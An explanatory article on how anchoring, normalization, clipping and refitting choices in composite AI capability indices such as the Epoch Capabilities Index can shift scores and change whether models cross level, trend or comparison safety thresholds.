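# How anchoring and normalization choices in composite AI capability scores can shift safety threshold decisions

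## How a composite capability score is built and how a safety threshold uses it

A composite capability score, also called an index, is a single number that summarizes how an AI model performs on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The research group Epoch AI publishes a prominent index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AI companies, outside evaluators and the drafters of proposed agreements now cite these scores when they argue that a model is or is not capable enough to need extra safeguards.

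A composite capability index has no natural zero or unit, so its makers choose both. They also choose which benchmarks to include and how to convert the raw results. Some of these choices could move a model across a safety threshold without any change in the model, while others change the reported numbers without affecting any threshold decision. Telling them apart takes a little algebra, starting from how researchers build the score.

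### Why one benchmark is not enough

As models improve, the best ones all score near a benchmark's maximum, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers call this saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) and found that 29 were saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and keeping the test questions private did little to prevent saturation.

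Whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends partly on a convention. Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that noise alone could produce. Suppose those two models score 93% and 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions. Using the full number of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 percentage points, so the 3-point gap is clearly real. But Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 100, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. The standard error is then 3.9 points, and noise alone could explain the gap. When they switched between these two conventions, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), yet only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighboring band. Similarly,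 the order of models by composite score is often more stable than any label that depends on a cut-off.

Even a new benchmark covers only part of the range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. At the other end, the much later o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an old and easy test of everyday reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, and the top scores in its data pass 90% at different times on different benchmarks. Measuring a trend over several years therefore requires combining benchmarks.

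The joining is necessary even for models of the same year, because some results are missing. Companies tend to drop old tests from their reports once models' scores are close together. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which several frontier models exceed 90, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. Indian models have their strongest results on those two tests, so there are few shared scores for a direct comparison. A company may also leave a test out because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove that the test is saturated.

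### The logistic model

The ECI and its relatives join benchmarks by borrowing from item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, on one scale. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, use this formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

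The left side is the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, between 0 and 1. $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. Only the difference between them enters the formula. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The benchmark slope $\alpha_b$, which psychometricians call discrimination, sets how sharply the expected score rises with capability.

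Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4 on the ECI scale), WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model at 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so the formula gives it $\sigma(0.08 \times 4.6) = 59\%$ on WeirdML and $\sigma(0.21 \times 4.6) = 72\%$ on ARC-AGI. A model at 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and about 25% on ARC-AGI. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

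Saturation follows from the same curve. When a model's expected score on ARC-AGI is 50%, one more ECI point raises it by about 5 percentage points. At 95%, it raises the score by 1 percentage point, and at 99% by only 0.2, which is easily lost in the noise of a test run.

A computer estimates capability, difficulty and slope, which nobody observes directly, by searching for the set of values that best reproduces all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That is enough because the sets of benchmarks taken by different models overlap. If one model has taken MMLU and GPQA Diamond (a test of graduate-level science), and another has taken GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, the shared test puts all three benchmarks on one scale. Researchers call this linking, or stitching. It works only where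 the overlap is substantial, and Ho and colleagues left out every model with three or fewer benchmark results.

The formula makes the strong assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false in general. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The single number still predicts most scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

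A fitted capability also differs from an average score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that any evaluation result is an inference that presupposes a theory of capability. They note that answering equally many questions correctly does not guarantee equal ability in an IRT fit, because it also matters whether a model's mistakes fall on questions with steep or shallow slopes. Neither approach misreads the data, and the makers of an index choose between these theories before they choose a scale.

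### Normalizing the raw results

Before fitting or averaging, most index makers convert the raw results to a common range or unit. The word normalization covers several operations:

- Correction for guessing removes the score that blind chance would earn. With four options per question the chance level $g$ is 25%, and $(s-g)/(1-g)$ turns a raw score $s$ of 40% into 20%.
- Rescaling to 0–1 subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so that the result depends on which models supply the lowest and highest scores.
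- Standardizing subtracts the average of a group of models and divides by their standard deviation, which makes every score relative to that group.
- Clipping replaces extreme values with a limit. Epoch AI moves scores of exactly 0 and 1 to 0.001 and 0.999, because the probability distribution in its model cannot produce the end points.

The first three of these can change a ranking when an index averages its benchmarks. For example, suppose two hypothetical models take a multiple-choice test with four options per question and an open-ended test. Model A scores 70% and 50%, an average of 60%. Model B scores 80% and 39%, an average of 59.5%, so A leads. After correction for guessing, the multiple-choice scores become 60% for A and 73.3% for B. The averages are now 55% for A and 56.2% for B, so B leads. The correction widened differences on the multiple-choice test by a third and left the open-ended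 scores unchanged, which amounts to giving the multiple-choice test more weight.

An IRT model can account for some of this through its slopes. It can also include the guessing floor in the curve, as does the three-parameter model described in *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025). The basic formula above has no such floor, so it fits a four-option test badly at the low end unless the scores are corrected for guessing.

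### What the data cannot settle

Once the raw results are in order, two features of the scale remain open, and no quantity of further test results will close them. Add any constant $\delta$ to every capability and every difficulty:

$$\alpha_b\big((C_m+\delta)-(D_b+\delta)\big) = \alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)$$

The constant cancels, and every predicted score stays as it was. Now divide every capability and difficulty by a positive number $k$, and multiply every slope by $k$:

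$$(k\alpha_b)\left(\frac{C_m}{k}-\frac{D_b}{k}\right) = \alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)$$

Again nothing observable changes. In the ARC-AGI example, a model at 150 facing a difficulty of 145.4 with a slope of 0.21 has the same expected score as a model at 15 facing a difficulty of 14.54 with a slope of 2.1. (A negative $k$ would satisfy the equation too, but it would turn the scale upside down, with better models lower. Requiring positive slopes rules it out.)

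So some convention has to set the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues fixed the slope of the WinoGrande benchmark at 1 and its difficulty at 0. A model or benchmark with values fixed for this purpose is called an anchor. Truong and Koyejo list two other ways to set the zero: making the abilities or the difficulties sum to zero, or using a Bayesian prior centered on zero. *Item-response theory models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, also uses the prior. Epoch AI first fits scores on a raw scale where the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1, then converts them to published units by holding two models at fixed values.

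All of these are legitimate, and none is more accurate than the others. Within a single fit, moving from one convention to another has the form

$$C' = p + qC, \qquad q > 0$$

where $p$ moves the zero and $q$ changes the unit. It is the same kind of change as going from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

### What survives a change of scale

Measurement theorists worked out the consequences of arbitrary scale choices decades ago. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that if inches and centimeters are equally good, researchers should use only statistics that do not depend on which unit they choose. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, formalized this idea by defining a numerical statement as meaningful only if every permitted change of scale leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. They call scales with a free zero and a free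 unit interval scales, and the consequences for these scales take only a few lines to derive.

Take any models 1 to 4 and apply $C' = p + qC$. A level obviously changes, since $p$ and $q$ both enter it. In a difference the zero cancels but the unit remains:

$$C'_1 - C'_2 = q\,(C_1 - C_2)$$

Because $q$ is positive, the difference keeps its sign, and so the ranking of the models survives. In a ratio of two differences the unit cancels as well:

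$$\frac{C'_1 - C'_2}{C'_3 - C'_4} = \frac{q\,(C_1 - C_2)}{q\,(C_3 - C_4)} = \frac{C_1 - C_2}{C_3 - C_4}$$

A ratio of two levels has no such luck, because $(p+qC_1)/(p+qC_2)$ equals $C_1/C_2$ only when $p$ is zero or the two models are level.

Suppes and Zinnes illustrate this with the weather. If today's high is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius the same highs are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15, so "ten percent hotter" is true only in Fahrenheit. The ratio between two temperature changes, however, is the same in both scales. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second whether measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

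The guarantee covers only linear changes within a single fit. A curved rescaling, which stretches one part of the scale more than another, can change a ratio of differences between scores without changing the ranking. If the makers of an index refit it using new data or methods, models can move relative to one another, and no conversion formula undoes that.

### Where a threshold meets the number

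A frontier safety threshold is the point at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, because a model could contribute to severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the nonprofit evaluator METR, covers twelve companies with published policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. Most of these thresholds are described in words. One of Anthropic's, in the version METR quotes, concerns the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft says it keeps its thresholds qualitative for flexibility. The policies of xAI and Magic instead rely heavily on benchmark numbers. Threshold wording can also change. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), the commentator thezvi observed that Anthropic's definitions had become more specific, and expected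 a laboratory to modify a threshold if a model crossed it only technically and harmlessly.

Laws often use training compute instead, at least to decide which models they cover. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$. The EU's accompanying Code of Practice asks developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities.

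Index scores usually serve as evidence of whether a model fits a description. For example, hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* records that Anthropic used its own version of the ECI in the safety-policy evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes developers combining test results with expert judgment and broader context. This limits the damage a poorly chosen scale can do, since people interpret the score before a decision is made. The scale matters more when a rule ties the decision more directly to the index score.

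Such rules take three forms. A level threshold triggers at a given score. A trend threshold triggers at a given rate of growth. A comparison threshold triggers when a new model scores higher than a named earlier one, the reference model. All three have counterparts in current practice or proposals. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal for "common limits" that laboratories would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. These would be level thresholds on training loss and other measurements. Ho and colleagues test for a doubling in the rate of progress. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower than one already judged safe to release.

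Three models from Ho and colleagues' fit illustrate how each form behaves when the scale changes. The left column gives the models' published scores on the WinoGrande scale, and the right column gives the same scores after multiplying by 200 and adding 300, an arbitrary but equally valid scale. "High" marks a setting in which the model reasons for longer.

| | Original scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
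| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 620 |
| o1-mini-high (September 2024) | 2.16 | 732 |
| GPT-5-high (August 2025) | 2.65 | 830 |
| Growth per year, GPT-4 to o1-mini-high | 0.37 | 75 |
| Growth per year, o1-mini-high to GPT-5-high | 0.53 | 107 |
| Later growth rate divided by earlier | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5-high score divided by o1-mini-high score | 1.23 | 1.13 |

A threshold that only checks whether a model scores above a named model gives the same result on both scales. For example, a rule covering every model that scores above o1-mini-high includes GPT-5-high and excludes GPT-4 on either scale. Adding a percentage margin can make the result depend on the scale. A rule for models "more than 20% above o1-mini-high" includes GPT-5-high on the original scale, where it scores 23% higher, but excludes it on the second, where it scores 13% higher. A margin defined as a share of the gap between two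 named models avoids this problem. Ho and colleagues use this kind of unit when they refer to "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", and o1-mini-high is about half a jump above GPT-4 on both scales.

Trend thresholds divide according to their wording. A limit of 0.5 points a year depends on the unit, and on the second scale it has to become 100 points a year. The zero does not matter, because it cancels in the growth. A limit on the slope ratio, the growth rate after a chosen break date divided by the rate before it, needs no conversion at all: 1.43 is 1.43 on both scales. (Three models are enough for the arithmetic but far too few to estimate a trend.)

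A level threshold keeps its meaning only if it is converted whenever the scale changes. A limit of 2.5 on the original scale becomes $300 + 200 \times 2.5 = 800$ on the second, and GPT-5-high is the only one of the three models above it on either scale. Leaving the limit at 2.5 would be an obvious mistake when scores run to 830, but a smaller change is easier to miss. Suppose Ho and colleagues had put their zero at a benchmark 0.2 points harder than WinoGrande. Every score would be 0.2 lower. GPT-5-high would score 2.45 and fall below an unchanged limit of 2.5, although no model or test result had changed. There is no documented case of a safety decision going wrong in this way.

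A rule writer can avoid the problem by defining the limit relative to the scores of specific models instead of as a bare number. For example, a score of 2.5 lies 86% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high, and that position stays the same under any linear change of scale. However, the limit then depends on those two models' test results, and it moves if a refit changes either model's score.

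## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a scale fixed by two models

In 2025, Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to a single benchmark, WinoGrande. The public ECI, which Epoch AI built on the same method, instead fixes the scores of two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the statistical fit used to compute the index but kept both anchors.

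### From a benchmark to a pair of models

Ho and colleagues suggest reading their scores against a pair of well-known models, and Epoch AI built that advice into the units of the public index. If $A$ is the raw capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $B$ that of GPT-5 and $C$ that of any other model, the published score is

$$S = 130 + 20\,\frac{C-A}{B-A}$$

One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model at 160 is ahead of GPT-5 by half that distance.

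The formula also cancels shifts in the raw scale, where the average benchmark difficulty is always zero. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Suppose Epoch AI adds another with a raw difficulty of 4.2. The average rises from 0 to 0.1, so the program has to subtract 0.1 from every difficulty and every capability to return it to zero. All the models then look slightly worse on the raw scale. The 0.1 cancels in the published score because $A$, $B$ and $C$ all fall by the same amount. A change in the raw unit, which depends on the average slope of the benchmarks, also cancels.

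Epoch AI announced the new fit on November 4, 2026 (*Our latest work*). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026) lists its advantages as better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Ho and colleagues looked for the one set of values that fits the data best, while a Bayesian fit produces many sets that are all plausible given the data. Each set, called a draw, contains a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a standard run of four chains with 1,000 draws each. The program converts each draw separately with the formula above. A model's published score is the average of its converted values, and its 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile.

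### Where the anchors' uncertainty goes

The conversion sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exactly 130 and GPT-5 to exactly 150 in every draw, so neither score has an uncertainty interval. Epoch AI's estimates of these two models' abilities are still no more certain than its estimates for other models. The conversion shifts the uncertainty about the two anchors into every other model's score, as three invented draws show.

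| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raw | GPT-5, raw | Model X, raw | Model X, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 178.9 |
| Draw 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 174.0 |
| Draw 3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 170.0 |

Model X has the same raw capability in all three draws, and only GPT-5's varies. After conversion, GPT-5 is fixed at 150 and Model X's score ranges over nine points. This is a sound way to treat the uncertainty if readers interpret each interval as Epoch AI does, as describing a model's position relative to the anchors.

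Intervals tend to widen with distance from the anchors. In Epoch AI's table of September 1, 2026, which predates the Bayesian fit and uses repeated refits to resampled data, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (score 149.6), 3.7 for GPT-5.4 (156.5), 6.4 for Claude Fable 5 (162.5), and nearly 18 for Meta's early LLaMA-7B (96.0). The number of results a model has and how informative the benchmarks are at its level also matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024 scores within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet its interval is 6.6 points wide.

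A level threshold is subject to the full uncertainty in a model's score. If a rule applies at 160, Claude Fable 5's interval of 159.3 to 165.8 leaves some doubt about whether the model has reached it. A comparison threshold is often less uncertain than the two models' intervals suggest, because errors in the anchors shift both scores together. GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7, has an interval that overlaps Fable 5's almost entirely, but an error of one point in GPT-5 would shift each model by about 1.6 points and change the gap between them by only 0.04. For a comparison, the share of draws in which one model is ahead of the other is therefore more useful than two separate intervals, and a Bayesian fit gives it directly.

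### How far an anchor error reaches

The size of the effect follows from differentiating the formula:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial B} = -\frac{20\,(C-A)}{(B-A)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A} = \frac{20\,(C-B)}{(B-A)^2}$$

These are changes per unit of raw capability. One published point corresponds to $(B-A)/20$ raw units, and multiplying by that gives the effect of placing an anchor one point too high:

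$$\text{GPT-5 too high: } -\frac{S-130}{20} \qquad\qquad \text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet too high: } +\frac{S-150}{20}$$

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that level, placing GPT-5 one point too high lowers the score by about $44/20 = 2.2$ points, and placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet one point too high raises it by about $24/20 = 1.2$ points. These figures are derivative approximations; the exact change for GPT-5 is 2.1 points downward if it is placed a point too high and 2.3 upward if it is placed a point too low. If both anchors are a point too high, the effects add up to $-1$, because every other model is then a point too low relative to them.

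Halfway between the anchors, at 140, either error shifts a score by only half a point. Beyond GPT-5, the effect of each error grows by 0.05 points for every point of progress. Safety thresholds apply to frontier models, and if an index is anchored to past models, errors in those anchors distort frontier scores more as the frontier advances.

These amounts are easier to judge as time. Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point every 3.7 weeks. If a rule applies at 174 and GPT-5 sits one point too high, the best models must reach 176.2 on the correct scale before the index shows 174, which takes about eight weeks longer. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits one point too high instead, the index shows 174 when the correct score is 172.8, about four and a half weeks early.

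One source of doubt about the anchor is that "GPT-5" can refer to the model running with different amounts of reasoning. In an early Epoch AI table, which covers models up to September 2025, GPT-5 scores exactly 150.00 on its medium setting and 149.63 on high. In a later Epoch AI table, the high setting is at 150.00 and has no interval, so the anchor seems to have moved from medium to high. In the early fit, this change would stretch the gap between the two anchor models from 19.63 points to 20 and raise a model at 174 to 174.8, an increase equivalent to about three weeks of progress.

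In the early table, GPT-5 also did better on the high setting than on the medium one on both difficult mathematics benchmarks, OTIS Mock AIME (91% against 87%) and FrontierMath (27% against 25%), yet its overall score was lower on high. Either the high setting must have done worse on other benchmarks, or the two settings were run on different sets of tests. A minor news site, AIgazine, reported that Epoch AI had found and corrected a bug in its scoring of GPT-5, and credited it with disclosing the mistake and sharing its code. Because GPT-5 is an anchor, such a bug affects the whole index, rather than a single entry as it would for most models.

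### Two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an improved one that October. Epoch AI uses the June version as an anchor, fixed at exactly 130. Its tables put the October version at 133.6 in the early fit and 134.3 in September 2026. The short description of the scale, "Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130", does not include a date, so someone who rebuilds the index from it could pick the wrong model.

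The table in Ho and colleagues' paper lists both versions of Sonnet, so the effect of the mistake can be calculated. A hypothetical analyst converts the paper's raw scores to a 130–150 scale, with GPT-5-high (2.65) as the upper anchor and either Sonnet version as the lower.

| | June version (raw 1.81) | October version (raw 1.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance to GPT-5-high | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Published points per raw unit | 23.8 | 29.4 |
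| Growth of 0.55 raw units a year | 13.1 points a year | 16.2 points a year |
| A future model at raw 3.5 | 170.2 | 175.0 |
| GPT-4 of March 2023 (raw 1.60) | 125.0 | 119.1 |

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 raw units a year. The October version is closer to GPT-5, so the same 20 points cover a shorter raw distance. This makes progress look 24% faster and raises the future model's score by almost five points. If a rule applied at 172, or to growth above 15 points a year, two analysts with identical data would get opposite results, while both believed they had followed the description.

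The mix-up is a linear change of scale, so it doesn't change the order of the models, the ratio between growth rates, or leads expressed in time. The future model is 20.2 points ahead of GPT-5-high in one column and 25.0 in the other, but dividing each lead by its column's growth rate gives 1.5 years in both.

The score of a third model, GPT-4, exposes the error. Epoch AI's early table puts it at 125.7, close to the 125.0 in the June column and far from 119.1. Most other models in the paper also score close to their published values when the June version is the anchor. Claude 2, for example, scores 120.2 against 119.9, and GPT-4.5 scores 136.7 against 136.5. The gap is larger for OpenAI's o3, at 146.7 against 144.3. The paper and the public index used different collections of results, and no choice of anchors can remove the discrepancies this causes.

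### What a refit moves

Epoch AI estimates all the values jointly, so a new result for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, in turn, the scores of other models tested on it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". The two anchor scores are fixed, so only the other values can change.

Epoch AI's early fit used 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks. The following table shows how much changed between that fit and the one from September 1, 2026, before the Bayesian update.

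| Model | Early fit | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B (April 2023) | 99.9 | 93.9 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024, anchor) | 130.0 | 130.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 133.6 | 134.3 | +0.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |
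| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 | −0.4 |

The change of GPT-5 setting explains very little of this, since it would raise o3 by 0.3 points and o3 rose by 2.8. No other linear conversion can reconcile the two columns either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro fell while models above and below it, including Grok 4 and GPT-4, rose. New results and new benchmarks changed the models' relative positions. Some models moved more than "slightly" suggests, although Epoch AI may also have had new results for those particular models.

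Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was two points ahead of o3 in the early fit and 1.2 points behind it in September 2026. A rule covering any model that scores above o3 would have applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro at first but not later, though neither model had changed. A refit can therefore change which models such a rule covers, even though a change of anchors cannot. The reversal appears in Epoch AI's published scores, but there is no record of a safety decision that depended on this comparison.

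Intervals do not fully account for such changes. The early score for o3, 144.3, is below its September interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The early score for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is 2.5 points below its later interval. An interval expresses uncertainty given one dataset and one method. The additional uncertainty from moving between fits is called link error, and it affects any rule that compares this year's score with last year's limit.

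The same thing happened at the frontier over one summer. In June 2026, the Pakistani news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had set a record with an ECI score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the September fit, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7. Allowing for rounding in the June figures, each had gained about one to two points, and their order hadn't changed. A hypothetical threshold at an ECI score of 162 would have exempted Fable 5 in June but covered it in September.

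To calculate separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using their results in each domain (*Domain-specific ECI*). The cybersecurity score also uses benchmarks from outside the general index. These scores need no separate anchors. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The same approach could keep a threshold's scale fixed for a while if new models were scored using the existing benchmark values, but errors in the old difficulties would persist and the benchmarks would eventually saturate.

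### Settings, entry rules and perfect scores

A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it is allowed. The early table lists reasoning settings separately. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.1 there without extended reasoning and 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of it. That 4.4-point difference equals about four months of progress at the frontier. Later tables have one entry per model, and where Epoch AI names the setting, it is one that allows a lot of reasoning, such as "high" for o3 or 59,000 tokens for Sonnet 4.5.

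Using a model's best setting makes sense for safety, since a dangerous ability is present even if most users never pay for it. But an old model's score can then rise when someone tests it with a larger allowance. A rule that compares a new model on its best setting with a reference model on an ordinary one will also exaggerate the new model's advance.

Epoch AI also scores a model only if it has enough results. The *FAQ* requires at least four benchmark results. Under the Bayesian method, at least four must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalization. A model that meets this requirement keeps all its results, including those near 0 and 1.

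Under the logistic formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is between 10% and 90% only if its capability is within $2.2/\alpha_b$ points of the benchmark's difficulty. That range is 135 to 156 for ARC-AGI and 118 to 173 for WeirdML, which has a gentler slope. A model at 174 should score above 90% on both, so neither would count toward the four benchmarks it needs for an ECI score. As benchmarks saturate, a very capable model could go without an ECI score until Epoch AI has tested it on enough harder ones. The drafters of a rule that applies "above 170" would therefore have to specify whether it covers models without a score.

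For models that do qualify, the Bayesian update changed how much a nearly perfect result counts. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which treats an error of a given size alike anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's new model expects less noise near the ends. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ the noise of the benchmark at 50%, the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

At $\mu = 0.95$ this is only 44% of its value at the midpoint. If ARC-AGI's noise is 0.1, the central value in Epoch AI's prior, a single result near 95% would locate a model to within about 10 ECI points (one standard deviation) with equal noise everywhere, and to within 4.4 under the new assumption. Benchmarks close to saturation therefore influence the strongest models' scores more than they would under least squares.

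Perfect results raise a further difficulty, because Epoch AI clips them to 0.999. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of this substitute affects the results. The formula for the beta distribution, which Epoch AI uses to describe the noise, shows why. It contains the factor

$$(1-y)^{(1-\mu)\kappa-1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

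where $y$ is the recorded score. With $\sigma_b = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is 24. Now compare two explanations of a perfect result, one in which the model's expected score is 95% and one in which it is 90%. Recording the result as 0.9999 instead of 0.999 makes $1-y$ ten times smaller, and the evidence for 95% over 90% becomes $10^{24 \times 0.05}$, or about 16, times stronger. On ARC-AGI those two explanations are 3.6 ECI points apart. Other results for the same model will dilute the effect, and the final score will move by less. Under least squares the substitution would hardly matter, since it changes the recorded score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

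This choice of clipping value mainly affects models with perfect results, which tend to be the newest. Its effect doesn't show in the anchor scores, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stayed at 130 and 150 through the Bayesian update, however much it changed other models' scores.

Claude Fable 5.2's score is an example of how this can mislead. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted in September reaches 168 by mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164.5 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues describe the model's score of 174 as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The score is six points above the September line, equivalent to five months of progress. But the line is based on the old method and the score on the new one, so the update could account for some of the lead. Measuring how much would require a trend line fitted to the Bayesian scores.

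### Moving the anchors

The ECI's scaling is arbitrary, and Epoch AI may revisit the calibration points as new models and benchmarks arrive. Epoch AI says that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves", though differences between models and relative changes in the rate of progress have meaning. A safety rule triggered by an ECI score alone therefore relies on those absolute values. Epoch AI also describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but it adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion.

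There is a good case for moving the anchors at some point, because later scores at the frontier would be steadier. Suppose Epoch AI kept GPT-5 at 150 but replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Fable 5.2, fixed at 174. For a model at 180, a one-point error in the upper anchor would then shift the score by 1.25 points, compared with 2.5 points for a one-point error in GPT-5 now. A short formula would convert every old score and limit exactly, within a single fit at the moment of the change.

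The new arrangement would make older models' scores less stable. LLaMA-7B's score would shift by 3.3 points for each point of error in GPT-5, up from 1.7 today. The scale would also depend on a new record holder with only the results available in its first weeks, whereas GPT-5 has been evaluated for more than a year. The new model's raw position would probably change more than GPT-5's in later refits, and because its published score would be fixed, those changes would shift other models' scores instead.

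## Did progress double in 2024? A trend test on the same scale

A rule can avoid depending on the anchors by using a slope ratio, because the scale's zero and unit cancel when one growth rate is divided by another. Ho and colleagues built such a test and applied it to the years around 2024. The ratio for 2024 was 1.95, just short of the doubling the test was designed to detect. Other analyses of nearly the same data give ratios from 1.7 to above 2. Anthropic later used slope ratios in assessing Claude Mythos Preview.

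### A line with one bend

The test uses only frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. It fits two connected straight lines to their scores over time, estimating both slopes and the date where the lines meet. Progress counts as having accelerated if the second slope is more than twice the first.

On data from 2023 onward, the trend line bends in April 2024 (a caption in the paper gives March). Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it. Exact doubling would have required a later rate of 0.704, which is 0.015 units a year higher than the measured one. Over the 16 months from the bend to the release of GPT-5, this difference adds up to 0.02 units.

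Refitting moves scores by more than this. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 results from before 2023, GPT-5-high fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62. The ratio fell to about 1.7. They also ran 100 trials in which they dropped some benchmarks at random, and the overall growth rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of them. A slope ratio compares two such rates, each estimated from fewer models, so it probably varies more.

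### What an alarm at 2 is worth

To check how reliable the test was, Ho and colleagues ran it on synthetic data with a known answer. In one typical setup, 600 models appear over ten years, and their capabilities rise steadily until 2027, when the rate doubles. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. Each model is scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the program has to estimate the models' capabilities from those scores before it can look for a change in the rate of progress.

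With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the test detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had little effect, as the test detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

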